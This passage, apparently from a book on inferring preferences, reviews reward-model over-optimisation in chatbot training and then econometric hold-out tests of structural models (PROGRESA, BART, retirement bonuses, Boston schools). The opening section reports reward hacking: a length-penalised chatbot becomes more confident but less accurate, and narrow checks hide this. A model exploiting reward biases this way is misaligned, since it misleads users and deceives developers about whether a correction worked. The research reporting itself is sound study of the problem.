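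Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. Let M be the number of comparisons and K a measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from where they began (the KL divergence). In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

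where σ is the spread of true rewards among answers and p is the chance that an answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. Even a perfect reader of the data can do no better than pick the best of those, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve improves only with the square root of log n.

They tested this with a stand-in of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, each trained on a number of comparisons, M, between 600 and 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers, had the reward model choose the best from samples of various sizes, and recorded the highest true reward it achieved. √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this reward for the smallest model with noise-free ratings. Log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth in proportion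 to M (57.1%) or √M (80.3%) fitted badly. More data therefore helps very slowly, since √log M is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600.

Removing a known bias can also make optimisation exploit a different one. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small chatbot against a leading reward model, with and without a penalty for length. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have thought the penalty had worked.

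They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has gone or moved, even if the true reward of every answer is known. The proof uses four chatbots with different starting habits. The corrected reward model looks identical on the test set for all four, but optimising it improves one chatbot cleanly and makes another worse. Developers therefore have to examine the answers that the chatbot produces after optimisation, and track other biases as well as the one they targeted. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published correction methods and found that none of the papers reported enough evidence of this kind.

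### Would more comparisons help?

In econometrics, an identification problem is one that unlimited data of the same kind can't solve. By that standard, sensitivity to rewording is mostly a shortage of data, since the right score for a paraphrase is obvious and training on paraphrases helps. Over-optimisation is also largely a shortage of data, although the slow growth with M makes collecting comparisons at random an inefficient way to fix it.

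Incidental features can belong to either category. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give conditions under which comparisons identify how changing an answer would affect people's preferences. One condition is that every combination of the features that matter has some chance of appearing in the data. If longer answers are usually more accurate, a large enough dataset will include some long, wrong answers, which make it possible to separate the effects of length and accuracy. If length and accuracy always go together, more comparisons won't separate their effects.

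Causal training methods try to supply the missing combinations or make the network ignore the irrelevant feature. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds artificial pairs that differ in one relevant quality, and pairs labelled as ties that differ only in something irrelevant. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) divides the network's internal representation into a part that should determine the reward and a part that shouldn't. The researchers tested this by putting a flattering phrase in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. Their reward model depended on the phrase much less than the strongest alternatives did. In tests like this, the researchers already know which feature is irrelevant. With real raters, somebody has to decide whether a feature such as agreement is a bias or part of what people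 want, and the comparisons alone may not be enough to tell.

It also matters who does the rating. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask technical questions and like technical answers. If users rate the answers to their own prompts, a reward model may learn to reward jargon whenever a question is technical, which would be wrong for a patient who asks the same thing. More ratings collected this way would repeat the error. Assigning prompts to raters at random and recording who the raters are would both help.

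Mistaking value for reward is the original form of the econometric problem. If raters judge how promising a step is, the fitted reward will include their forecast for the old environment, no matter how many comparisons they supply. To separate reward from forecast, developers would have to ask about outcomes separately from prospects, model the forecast explicitly, or collect judgements under different transition laws.

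When a program can check the outcome, developers don't need to ask about prospects. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and Mekala (2026) trained language models on tasks that need one to six calls to software tools. Rewards for matching a reference sequence of calls failed beyond the fourth step. Rewards based on whether the calls were valid, ran successfully and led to the right answer gave over 90% accuracy at every length, because the model could get credit for any sequence that worked. This approach isn't available for a conversation whose benefits, if any, appear weeks later.

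## How have structural models fared against randomised experiments?

Randomised experiments are a good way to test forecasts from a reward function inferred for real people. Researchers can compare a simulated robot's inferred reward directly with its true one, but nobody knows a real person's true reward. Suppose a government offers a grant to villages chosen by lottery. In *hold-out validation*, an economist estimates people's preferences using only the losing villages, forecasts the grant's effects, and compares the forecast with what happened in the winning villages.

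The lottery makes the two sets of villages alike, on average, in everything except the grant, including unmeasured tastes. If the forecast is wrong by more than chance would explain, the model is wrong. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, review such studies and give another reason for withholding some of the data. Economists tend to build models by trial and error, adding features until the model fits, so a good fit to the same data is weak evidence for the model.

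Schorfheide and Wolpin formalised this argument in 2016. In their account, a policymaker hires two modellers and rewards them for how well their models fit. If both modellers see all the data, they adjust their models to it and overstate the fit. In a numerical example, the policymaker does best by showing them only the treated group or only the untreated one. But the estimates then use less data, so a researcher who settled on a model in advance should use both groups.

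Data on people without a programme sometimes lack information needed to predict how they would respond to it. For example, some people who qualify for welfare don't claim it, perhaps because of the stigma. An economist can't estimate how strongly people feel about this stigma from those who have never had welfare to claim, and a forecast that ignored it would overstate the number of claimants. The economist can instead estimate the model on the group with the programme and hold out the group without it.

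### Early comparisons

David Wise ran a hold-out test in 1985, using an experiment that offered rent subsidies to randomly chosen low-income families. He estimated the demand for housing from the families without a subsidy, forecast how the subsidised families would respond, and compared the forecast with the measured effect. Todd and Wolpin know of no other hold-out test that used a randomised experiment before their own, two decades later.

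Economists had already compared models with experiments in other ways. In the 1970s, American researchers tested a negative income tax, which guarantees poor families a minimum income and withdraws it gradually as they earn more. In 1987, Burtless summarised many comparisons between these experiments and estimates from non-experimental data. Working hours responded somewhat more to taxes in the non-experimental estimates than in the experiments, but the experiments had design problems, so it wasn't clear which to believe.

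In 1986, Robert Lalonde tested several standard ways of estimating a training programme's effect without a randomised control group. The estimates differed widely from each other and from the experimental result. These methods estimated the effect of an existing programme rather than forecasting the effect of a new one, but Todd and Wolpin think the result helped turn economists towards experiments and away from formal models of behaviour.

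### A grant that no family had received

In 1997, Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families to keep their children in school. The monthly grant rose from 70 pesos in the third grade to 225 for boys and 255 for girls in the ninth. Total payments, including a smaller health component, came to about a quarter of an average family's income. The government randomly chose 320 villages to start receiving grants in 1998 and left 186 as controls.

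Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, tried to forecast the programme's effect using only data from families who had received no grant. (They published the study in 2006 as *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, but the figures here come from the 2003 version.) School was free up to the ninth grade, so all the families in the data had paid the same for it, and economists couldn't extrapolate from past prices.

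The solution was to use the wages children could earn if they weren't at school. Suppose 60% of families send their child to school in places where a child can earn 500 pesos a month, and 70% do in places where a child can earn 400. If families have the same preferences in both places, a grant of 100 pesos a month should raise attendance from 60% to 70% where the wage is 500, because it reduces the family's cost of schooling from 500 to 400.

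A grant also leaves the family better off. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, show how to allow for this. Let y be the parents' income, w the child's wage and τ the grant, and let s be 1 if the child goes to school and 0 if the child works. The family can then spend

y + w(1 − s) + τs = (y + τ) + (w − τ)(1 − s)

The right-hand side is the budget of a family with no grant, an income of y + τ and a child's wage of w − τ. Take a family with an income of 660 pesos and a child who could earn 550. With a grant of 200, it has 860 pesos if the child goes to school and 1,210 if the child works. A family with no grant, an income of 860 and a wage of 350 has the same choice. An economist can therefore forecast how the first family will respond to the grant by looking at what families like the second already do, without assuming a formula for their preferences.

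This method no longer works if children can also stay at home without a job. If their children did so, the first family would have 660 pesos, with neither the wage nor the grant, but the second would have 860. Staying at home was common. In 1997, 44% of 15-year-old girls in the 2003 study were neither at school nor in paid work.

The 2003 model is much more detailed. Each year, a couple decides whether to have another child and whether each child aged 6 to 15 will go to school, stay at home or, from the age of 12, work for pay. The couple gets a payoff from what the family consumes, from having children, and from the children's schooling and time at home. Households belong to one of three unobserved types, which differ in tastes and earning power. Todd and Wolpin solve the couple's problem backwards from the wife's 59th birthday, with a discount factor of 0.95, and look for the preferences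 that make the recorded choices most probable. They chose the exact form of the payoffs partly by how well it fitted the data, and this kind of trial and error makes a hold-out test necessary.

The estimates of children's wages are less secure than the simple example suggests, because the data show wages only for the children who worked, about 8% of those aged 12 to 15. Todd and Wolpin have to infer what the others could have earned, and they estimate that the average wage offer was about a third of the average wage paid. This inference is easier if something affects wages without affecting how much families value a child's time at home. They suggest the distance to the nearest city, but its estimated effect on children's wages was only a quarter of its standard error. They point out that the way wages rise with age could also serve this purpose, so the forecast seems to depend largely on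 age and on the assumed formulas.

### Right for girls, too high for boys

In the villages with grants, the model predicted that 74.9% of girls aged 12 to 15 would attend school, and 74.4% did. For boys, it predicted 77.1%, and 76.3% did. The errors were larger among 14- and 15-year-olds, where the model's prediction was 6 points too low for girls and 4 points too high for boys. Younger children were easier to predict because almost all of them attended with or without a grant.

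But most of these children would have gone to school anyway, and the aim was to forecast how much the grant would *change* attendance. The next table compares the predicted and measured changes in percentage points. Todd and Wolpin made each prediction for three sets of families without grants. They measured each effect in three ways: by comparing the two sets of villages, by comparing the grant villages before and after, and by combining these two comparisons.

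| Children | Predicted effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–15 | 6.4 to 10.1 | 7.9 to 11.5 |
| Boys aged 12–15 | 7.7 to 10.8 | 3.1 to 6.8 |
| Girls aged 12–15 who were behind at school | 8.2 to 10.7 | 12.7 to 14.5 |
| Boys aged 12–15 who were behind at school | 10.6 to 11.8 | 4.0 to 7.4 |
| Girls aged 13–15 who were behind but had finished primary school | 16.2 to 25.9 | 7.1 to 21.2 |
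| Boys aged 13–15 who were behind but had finished primary school | 13.7 to 19.0 | 0.8 to 5.7 |

The model did well for girls as a whole, but it predicted that boys would respond about as much as girls, and boys responded much less. Its prediction of boys' attendance in the grant villages was nearly right, partly because two errors cancelled. It underestimated boys' attendance in the control villages in 1998, predicting 68.8% (the true figure was 72.5%), and it overestimated the grant's effect on boys.

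Some of the error for boys may be due to chance. Todd and Wolpin studied only families without land, which left a small sample of 262 boys of this age in the grant villages. In the full experiment, the effects for boys were larger and similar to those for girls. If chance explains some of the error, the model's forecast for boys was better than the table suggests.

The simpler matching method did no better for boys. Todd and Wolpin applied it to control families in which neither parent was self-employed, using each village's minimum wage for day labourers as the child's wage. The effects are again in percentage points.

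| Children | Predicted effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Girls aged 12–13 | 6.8 | 7.7 |
| Girls aged 14–15 | 9.9 | 14.8 |
| All girls aged 12–15 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| Boys aged 12–13 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Boys aged 14–15 | 5.7 | 1.6 |
| All boys aged 12–15 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The forecast for all boys looks good only because it was too low for the younger ones and too high for the older ones.

Control families eventually received grants too, and they might also have changed their behaviour if they expected this. Officials took care not to tell them, and the model fitted their choices about equally well before and after the programme began elsewhere, so Todd and Wolpin found no strong evidence of such a change.

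After testing the model, they used it to forecast the effects of policies that Mexico hadn't tried. Rawat and Rust liken this use of a structural model to crash-testing. The experiment didn't test any of these forecasts. Most children finished fifth grade anyway, but the model predicted that dropping the grants for the third to fifth grades would lose 30% of the gain in schooling for girls and 33% for boys, because the extra income helps families keep older children at school. Moving that money to later grades would more than make up for the loss, and would raise the share of children finishing ninth grade by 3 to 4 percentage points over the original programme at about the same cost. Paying every family 5,000 pesos a year unconditionally would achieve only about a fifth of the original programme's gain in schooling, at nine times the cost. A bonus of 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade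 would lead more children to do so, but slightly fewer would finish primary school, since families would concentrate on the children most likely to earn the bonus.

### Does a peso of grant count the same as a peso of wages?

Forecasting a grant's effect from wages assumes that a peso of grant affects schooling as much as a one-peso fall in the earnings a child gives up to attend school. In a 2012 study of the same experiment, Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago allowed the grant and the child's earnings to have different effects on schooling. To estimate the two effects separately, they needed data from families who had received the grant, so they fitted their model to both the treatment and control groups and had no group left to test it on.

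Attanasio and colleagues' model also differs from Todd and Wolpin's in that it treats each child's schooling as a separate decision, leaves out the option of staying at home, and takes the number of children as given. Yet the two models gave similar forecasts for doubling the grant, and both predicted large gains from moving money to older children. This agreement makes those forecasts more credible, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of peso count equally, because Attanasio and colleagues had fitted their model to families with grants.

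Evidence from the same programme suggests that the source of money can matter. When PROGRESA reached Mexican cities, Manuela Angelucci and Attanasio tried to predict how it would affect spending on food. They compared towns with and without the programme, though the towns had not been chosen at random. Families usually spend a smaller share of their money on food as they grow richer, and the model predicted that the grants would reduce this share, but it rose. The model correctly predicted that families would spend a larger share on high-protein food, but it underestimated the increase.

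When Angelucci and Attanasio re-estimated the model on families with grants, its parameters had changed substantially. Structural parameters are supposed to stay the same under this kind of change. Angelucci and Attanasio suggest that the model failed because it treats a household as having one set of preferences. PROGRESA paid its grants to women, which may have given them more say over spending. In households headed by single women, who had no partner to bargain with, the parameters stayed the same.

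### Paying teachers to turn up

Esther Duflo, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan studied a 2003 experiment with 120 rural schools in India, where teachers were often absent. In 60 randomly chosen schools, teachers had to take a photograph with their pupils at the start and end of each day, using a camera that recorded the time. They received a fixed sum for working 20 days in a month, plus 5% for each extra day and minus 5% for each day short, with a limit on the total deduction. Teachers in the other schools received the fixed sum whatever their attendance.

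The monthly total makes this a dynamic problem, because the value of turning up today depends on how many days the teacher has already worked and how many remain. For example, a teacher who has reached the limit on penalties loses nothing by missing another day. Duflo and colleagues estimated teachers' preferences in the schools with bonuses and forecast attendance in the schools without them, so here the control schools were the hold-out group.

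The forecasts were accurate, which also helped separate the effect of the bonuses from that of the cameras, since the experiment had introduced them together. If the cameras alone had improved attendance, perhaps because teachers disliked being watched, a model that attributed the whole improvement to the bonuses should have predicted too much attendance in the schools without cameras. It didn't, and Duflo and colleagues concluded that the cameras had done little beyond making the bonuses possible. This conclusion depends on the rest of the model being right, because an opposite error of the same size elsewhere in the model would have hidden an effect of the cameras.

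They then used the model to search for a better payment scheme, and found one that would achieve the same attendance for 22% less.

### The wider record

Todd and Wolpin's 2023 review lists 24 studies that combine structural models with randomised experiments or similar evidence. Twelve tested their forecasts on data they hadn't used for estimation. Todd and Wolpin describe seven of these forecasts as broadly successful.

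One success concerned housing in Boston. The Moving to Opportunity experiment gave some families a rent voucher that, for the first year, they could use only in neighbourhoods with little poverty, and gave others a voucher that they could use anywhere. Sebastian Galiani, Alvin Murphy and Juan Pantano estimated families' preferences from the first group and from families without vouchers. Their model then reproduced where the families with unrestricted vouchers moved.

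A study in Mozambique tested a change in beliefs rather than payments. Miller, de Paula and Valente asked 584 women how likely they thought they were to become pregnant and how well they thought different contraceptives worked. They used these answers to estimate the women's preferences, so they didn't have to assume that the women's beliefs were accurate. They then told a randomly chosen group the true risk of pregnancy. Among women who had underestimated the risk, the model predicted that the share intending to use contraception would rise by 4.8 percentage points, and it rose by 4.4. This is a good result for a method that measures beliefs directly, though it concerns intended rather than actual contraceptive use.

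Structural models failed most clearly when predicting the effects of welfare reforms. In the 1990s, American states typically reduced a family's welfare payments by a dollar for each dollar it earned. Experiments in Minnesota and Vermont cut this reduction to 62 and 75 cents respectively. Eleanor Jawon Choi estimated six versions of a model from the Minnesota control group. Some fitted the group's behaviour very well, but none predicted the experiments' results well. In Minnesota, the reform substantially reduced hours of work, while the models predicted a small fall or even a rise. In Vermont, the models predicted that more people would claim welfare, but there was no change.

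Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project topped up the earnings of long-term welfare recipients for up to three years if they found full-time work within a year. Lise, Seitz and Smith fitted a model of job search to the control groups in two provinces. It accurately forecast how quickly people in British Columbia would move into work, but predicted faster moves than occurred in New Brunswick. Explaining the New Brunswick results required a higher cost of searching for work than the control group's behaviour had indicated.

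The tally probably makes structural models look better than they are. A researcher whose forecast fails can revise the model and try again, and readers may see only the version that worked. Nobody can check that a researcher never looked at the hidden data. Duflo and colleagues used their control schools both to choose between versions of the model and to test it, so the schools weren't a fully independent test. Todd had earlier helped to measure PROGRESA's effect on enrolment, so she knew roughly what a successful forecast would look like. This may not have influenced the model, but a forecast is more convincing when the forecaster can't know the answer. Researchers also have no agreed standard for how close a forecast must be, and an imprecise experiment makes almost any forecast look acceptable.

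### Why most of these tests are easy

School grants and attendance bonuses add known amounts to people's payoffs. As we saw with the two-door game, every reward function that fits the old behaviour gives the same forecast after such a change, including reward functions that would be badly wrong after other changes. A successful forecast therefore can't show that the model has found the true reward function. It is still evidence that the model correctly measures how much people value money and handles the randomness in their choices well enough, and that the programme didn't alter their preferences.

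In Todd and Wolpin's model, parents value their children's education for its own sake. Real parents presumably also value it for the jobs it leads to, so the estimated payoff from schooling probably partly reflects their expectations about the labour market. A grant doesn't change those expectations, and the model can predict its effects well. If a factory opened nearby and hired only people who had finished ninth grade, the payoff would change, and we couldn't learn from the experiment by how much.

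This gives the failures more weight than the successes. Choi's models had to predict only the effect of letting people keep more of their earnings, under rules that were fully known, and their predictions were still wrong.

Most of the successful forecasts also stay close to what people had already experienced. The matching method shows this, because it can forecast only when it finds a family in the right position. It found no such family for 11% of boys under PROGRESA's actual grants, and for 64% when the grants were 50% larger. A fuller model can still forecast in these cases, but the forecast then comes from its formulas. Michael Keane and Wolpin deliberately tried a harder case. They estimated a model of work, welfare and childbearing in several American states and tested it on Texas, where benefits were much lower. They judged its forecasts plausible, and more so than those of a purely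 statistical model. But people in Texas may differ from people elsewhere in ways that random assignment would have balanced out.

An experiment is also usually too small and too short to show everything a permanent policy would do. If a national programme took many children out of work, employers might have to pay the remaining ones more, which would draw some children back out of school. Todd and Wolpin calculated that a 25% rise in children's wages would reduce the gain in schooling by 15% for girls and 31% for boys. They also predicted that children whose families could receive grants from the time of marriage would complete about half a year more schooling, a prediction that a two-year experiment couldn't check. But when they simulated families' whole histories from marriage, the model underestimated attendance without the grant by 6 to 10 percentage points among 12- to 15-year-olds.

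## How have forecasts made before real policy changes turned out?

Governments introduce most policies without a randomly chosen control group. When a city opens a railway or rewrites its school rules, everyone gets the change at once, and an economist can only compare the forecast with what happens next. The population, the economy and other policies may also change in the meantime, so the economist has to predict those changes correctly too. But an economist who publishes a forecast in advance can't adjust the model to fit the result, which was still possible in most of the experiments.

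### A railway that nobody had used

In the early 1970s, San Francisco was building an electric railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART). Planners usually forecast traffic with *gravity models*, which divide a city into zones and assume that traffic between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. It was very hard to predict the effect of a new railway with a gravity model. The economist Daniel McFadden describes his alternative in ACCESS Magazine (2002). His team surveyed individual travellers before the railway opened and interviewed them again in 1975.

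McFadden used the softmax rule, which economists call the *multinomial logit* model when people choose among several options. A train was a new option, but he could describe it by familiar features such as cost, waiting time and walking distance. The prediction works as long as people mind walking to the station as much as they mind walking to the bus stop.

| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
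|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. BART itself initially forecast 258,500 riders for 1975, but the actual number was 131,400, according to ACCESS Magazine.

McFadden thinks his team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and they predicted over a fifth too many bus journeys. He also wrote in 2001 that they had been lucky, given the forecast's margin of error (quoted in Pathak and Shi, 2017, *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*). The table is still good evidence for the method, because all four shares are roughly right, but the near-perfect figure for BART makes the model look more accurate than it was. Few later forecasts for railways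 in other American cities came close to the actual numbers, although McFadden's models were publicly available. The optimism of railway planners may explain this better than flaws in the models.

### A bonus for leaving

In 1982, a large American company offered its older office staff a bonus of three to twelve months' salary if they retired that year. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) used the offer to compare simple and complicated models in *Three Models of Retirement*. They fitted each model to the choices that 993 men aged 50 or over had made in 1980, then predicted departures by age in 1982 among the 800 who were still there. They did this years later, so it was a forecast only in that the estimates used no data from 1982.

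The simplest models were *probits*, statistical formulas that relate the chance of retiring to variables such as age and pension wealth. In the *option value* model, a worker compares retiring now with retiring at the best later date, and keeps working if waiting looks better. The most complicated models used *dynamic programming*, in which the worker also takes into account that he can decide again each year as his circumstances change. One version, with Gumbel taste shocks, is the soft Bellman model we have used throughout.

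The table shows the percentage of men at each age who left. The last column is for the version with Gumbel shocks.

| Age | Left in 1981 | Left in 1982 | Option value forecast for 1982 | Dynamic programming forecast for 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| 58 | 3.6 | 17.5 | 29.9 | 38.4 |
| 60 | 11.3 | 42.5 | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| 62 | 28.1 | 56.6 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| 64 | 36.7 | 71.4 | 44.5 | 62.2 |

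Both models correctly predicted a very large increase in retirement, though their predictions for individual ages were often off by ten percentage points or more. The probits did much worse, which was not apparent from their fit to the 1980 data. The next table shows the gap between predicted and actual retirements at each age as a chi-square statistic, where lower is better.

| Model | 1980, used for fitting | 1982, with the bonus |
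|---|---|---|
| Probit with age and a calculated gain from waiting | 35.5 | 108.2 |
| Probit with pension wealth, its growth over the next year, and pay | 28.2 | 67.5 |
| Option value | 53.5 | 37.5 |
| Dynamic programming, Gumbel shocks | 38.2 | 33.5 |
| Dynamic programming, normal shocks | 40.7 | 25.0 |

The first probit predicted almost no response to the bonus because it predicted retirement from age, which the bonus didn't change. Men had retired at certain ages largely because the pension rules rewarded retiring then. The second probit included the pension but used a one-year horizon, and greatly overpredicted retirement. The option value model fitted the old data worst of the five models but predicted retirement in 1982 better than both probits.

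The two dynamic programming models gave different estimates of how patient the men were. The estimated discount factor was 0.62 with Gumbel shocks and 0.92 with normal shocks. Both models could still forecast the effect of the bonus reasonably well because the bonus was a known sum paid almost at once, so its effect depended little on how the men valued the distant future.

Lumsdaine and colleagues then simulated raising the earliest age for claiming a state pension from 62 to 65, which nobody had tried. The Gumbel version predicted that retirement at 62 would fall from 26.9% to 17.7%, and the normal version predicted that it would fall from 24.1% to 20.5%. We can't tell from the bonus year which prediction to believe.

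Many earlier studies had no data on company pensions. To show how much this omission can matter, Lumsdaine and colleagues re-estimated the normal version using only the state pension. It then predicted that retirement at 62 would fall from 29.1% to 8.1%, because the model attributed the effects of both pensions to the state pension.

A follow-up paper, *Pension Plan Provisions and Retirement* (1992), included women and again found that the option value model predicted the effect of a retirement bonus about as well as dynamic programming did. Sylvester Schieber, a benefits consultant who commented on the original study, pointed out that employers want to know which people will leave as well as how many. He suspected that such bonuses often cause a company to lose its best workers, who can easily find another job. None of the models had been tested on predicting which workers would leave.

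### The complaint of 2010

By 2010, economists routinely used structural models to simulate mergers and regulations, but they seldom checked the results afterward. Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke complained about this in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, writing that "proponents of this work seem to favor it as a matter of principle". They wanted evidence that such simulations were reasonably accurate.

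Mergers are an obvious test of such forecasts. To simulate an airline merger, an economist first estimates from past sales how readily passengers switch airlines when fares change. The economist then assumes that each airline sets the most profitable fares it can, given its rivals' fares, and works out what costs would explain the observed fares. Finally, the economist recalculates the fares with two of the airlines under one owner. The new owner has a reason to charge more, because some passengers who leave one of its airlines will switch to the other.

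Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, simulated five American airline mergers of the 1980s and compared the predicted fares with the real ones. The standard method was generally inaccurate. Peters used information from after the mergers to trace the errors, and concluded that an important part came from the assumption about how airlines set fares. An earlier version of the paper, which covered six mergers, reported more favorable results for the method: the change of ownership could account for a large part of the rise in fares, and changes in costs or in the airlines' conduct accounted for most of the rest. In either version, an economist could have measured passengers' preferences correctly and still predicted the wrong fares.

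Later work has tried to improve the other parts of the model. Standard simulations let airlines change their fares but not their service. *Repositioning and market power after airline mergers* (Li, Mazur and colleagues, 2022) also lets airlines switch between non-stop and connecting flights after a merger. An airline may have good reasons to offer only connecting flights on a route, such as high costs. A model that leaves out these reasons may overestimate how readily the airline would start flying non-stop. Including them materially changed the predicted fares.

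The American oil company Tesoro bought BP's Los Angeles refinery in 2013, and Williams, in *Simulating a Homogenous Product Merger*, tested two forecasts of the purchase's effect on petrol prices. Two ways of measuring the effect suggested that it was small or zero. This evidence ruled out the forecast of the standard *Cournot* model, in which every firm decides how much to produce knowing that its output affects the price. It didn't rule out the forecast of a second model, in which some suppliers were too small to affect the price. This result is encouraging, but Williams tested the forecasts after the purchase had happened.

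A forecast about sales pay turned out better. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair (2011) modelled the sales force of an American contact-lens manufacturer, which paid commission only on sales above a quota. Under such a scheme, salespeople decide when to work hard based on how close they are to the quota and how this period's sales will affect the next one. Misra and Nair used the model to design a new scheme, which the company adopted. The sales staff changed their behaviour much as the model had predicted, and revenue rose by 9%. There was no control group, so some of that increase might have happened anyway.

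Angrist and Pischke's critics did not deny that more checks would be useful. Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston replied with examples from merger analysis and argued that we should judge a structural forecast against the alternatives. Someone who has to decide about a merger next month needs some kind of forecast. One alternative is to assume that the merger will have the same effect as past ones. Liran Einav and Jonathan Levin favoured more studies of past mergers, but doubted that the results would carry over from one merger to another. Michael Keane argued that experiments and natural experiments also depend on assumptions, which their users often leave unstated.

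I think both sides had a point, since the critics asked whether the forecasts were right and the defenders asked what else one could use.

 A direct answer to the critics required somebody to publish a forecast and wait.

### Forecasts for Boston's schools

Parag Pathak and Peng Shi published a choice model's predictions before a reform in Boston and then checked them. In a revised version of their paper, Pathak and Shi (2018) wrote that nobody had done this since McFadden.

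Families in Boston rank the public schools they would like, and a computer assigns the places. Each child first applies to the school at the top of their list. A school with too many applicants provisionally keeps those with the highest priority, such as children with a sibling there, and uses a lottery number to break ties. Rejected children apply to their next choice, and this repeats until there are no more applications to make. A family can't gain by misstating its preferences under this procedure, so the rankings should be an unusually accurate record of what families want.

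Until 2013, the city had three large zones, and families could choose any school in their zone or within a mile of home. The mayor wanted children to attend schools closer to home, and the city asked Pathak and Shi to forecast the effects of several plans. The city adopted a plan that gives each address its own list of every school within a mile plus the nearest schools in the better *tiers*, which are ratings based on test scores. Children enter at either K1 or K2, the grade when school becomes compulsory. For a typical K1 applicant, the new list added three schools, removed sixteen and kept nine.

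In theory, this change is easy to predict, because every reward function that fits the old choices should give the same prediction when options are removed. The added schools were new to some families, but others had ranked them for years, so the data already showed how popular they were.

### Two logit models and a rule of thumb

In January 2014, before families chose under the new rules, Pathak and Shi published their forecasts. The main model was a multinomial logit, in which the payoff of a school to a family is

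school's general appeal + Σ (weight × characteristic) + taste shock

The characteristics include the walking distance to the school, whether the child already attends it or has a sibling there, and whether it has a suitable programme for children learning English. Some weights vary with the family's race and the average income in its neighbourhood.

This model implies that if a school disappears from a family's list, the family's chances of choosing each of the other schools rise in the same proportion, even if one of them is very similar to the lost school. The second model, a *mixed* logit, relaxes this restriction by letting families who look identical in the data put different weights on distance, test scores and the school's racial mix. Its forecasts took so long to compute that Pathak and Shi could publish only the model's specification in advance and added the forecasts later.

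They compared both with a rule of thumb that needs no estimation. It assumes that children stay at their current school if they have one, and otherwise go where a sibling goes. Next, children learning English prefer programmes designed for them. After that, every family prefers a school in a better tier and, within a tier, the closer school. Boston's officials had used similar reasoning.

Pathak and Shi forecast three outcomes for each of 14 neighbourhoods. The first, *access*, is the chance that a child would get into a school in the top two tiers if the family ranked all such schools first. The other two are the average walking distance to the assigned school and the number of children left without a place. In a trial run that used 2012 data to predict 2013, the logits beat the rule of thumb on almost everything, so Pathak and Shi expected the same in 2014.

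### The wrong applicants

The table gives the root mean squared error across neighbourhoods, a measure of the typical miss. It leaves out the mixed logit because its results were almost identical to those of the simpler logit.

| Outcome | Rule of thumb, as forecast | Logit, as forecast | Rule of thumb, true applicants | Logit, true applicants | Logit refitted to 2014 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
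| K1 access (points) | 26 | 13 | 22 | 5 | 7 |
| K1 distance (miles) | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| K1 children without a place | 30 | 22 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| K2 access (points) | 13 | 15 | 22 | 12 | 13 |
| K2 distance (miles) | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| K2 children without a place | 34 | 41 | 15 | 14 | 14 |

The first two columns of figures show the forecasts as Pathak and Shi made them. The logit was clearly more accurate for K1, but for K2 the rule of thumb was slightly more accurate on access and on the number of children without a place. The logit's 95% ranges for K2 were also too narrow. They contained the true access figure in only 36% of neighbourhoods and the true number of children without a place in only 14%.

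To forecast these outcomes, one needs to know who will apply as well as what they will choose. Pathak and Shi had projected the applicants from the previous four years, and the projection was badly wrong:

| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| New K1 applicants | 2,652 | 2,313 |
| New K2 applicants | 2,196 | 1,875 |
| K2 applicants already in the system | 1,482 | 2,051 |
| K2 applicants learning English | 30.8% | 14.6% |

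When the models were given the true applicants, the logit did at least a little better than the rule of thumb on every outcome. The rule of thumb's error for K2 access rose from 13 points to 22, because its errors about applicants had been cancelling its errors about choices. Another check combined families' real choices with the forecast number of applicants from each neighbourhood, so the model of choice couldn't cause any error. The error for K1 children without a place was 22, the same as in the original forecast.

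Some of these mistakes were avoidable. Pathak and Shi had misunderstood how the district recorded children who moved up a grade, which is probably why they predicted too few of these children. But they could hardly have foreseen that another office would change the language test, which halved the share of K2 applicants who counted as English learners.

The shortage of new applicants is harder to classify. Applicant numbers had been rising. Either the city had fewer young children than expected, or more families had chosen charter schools, private schools or other districts. In the second case, the model left out a choice that families were making, possibly in response to the reform. The data can't show which explanation is right.

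### Did families still want the same things?

The last column of the table gives the most direct evidence on whether preferences changed. Pathak and Shi re-estimated the logit from the choices families made after the reform. If preferences had changed in a way that mattered, the new estimates should have predicted the outcomes much better than the old ones. The new estimates did no better overall, and slightly worse on access.

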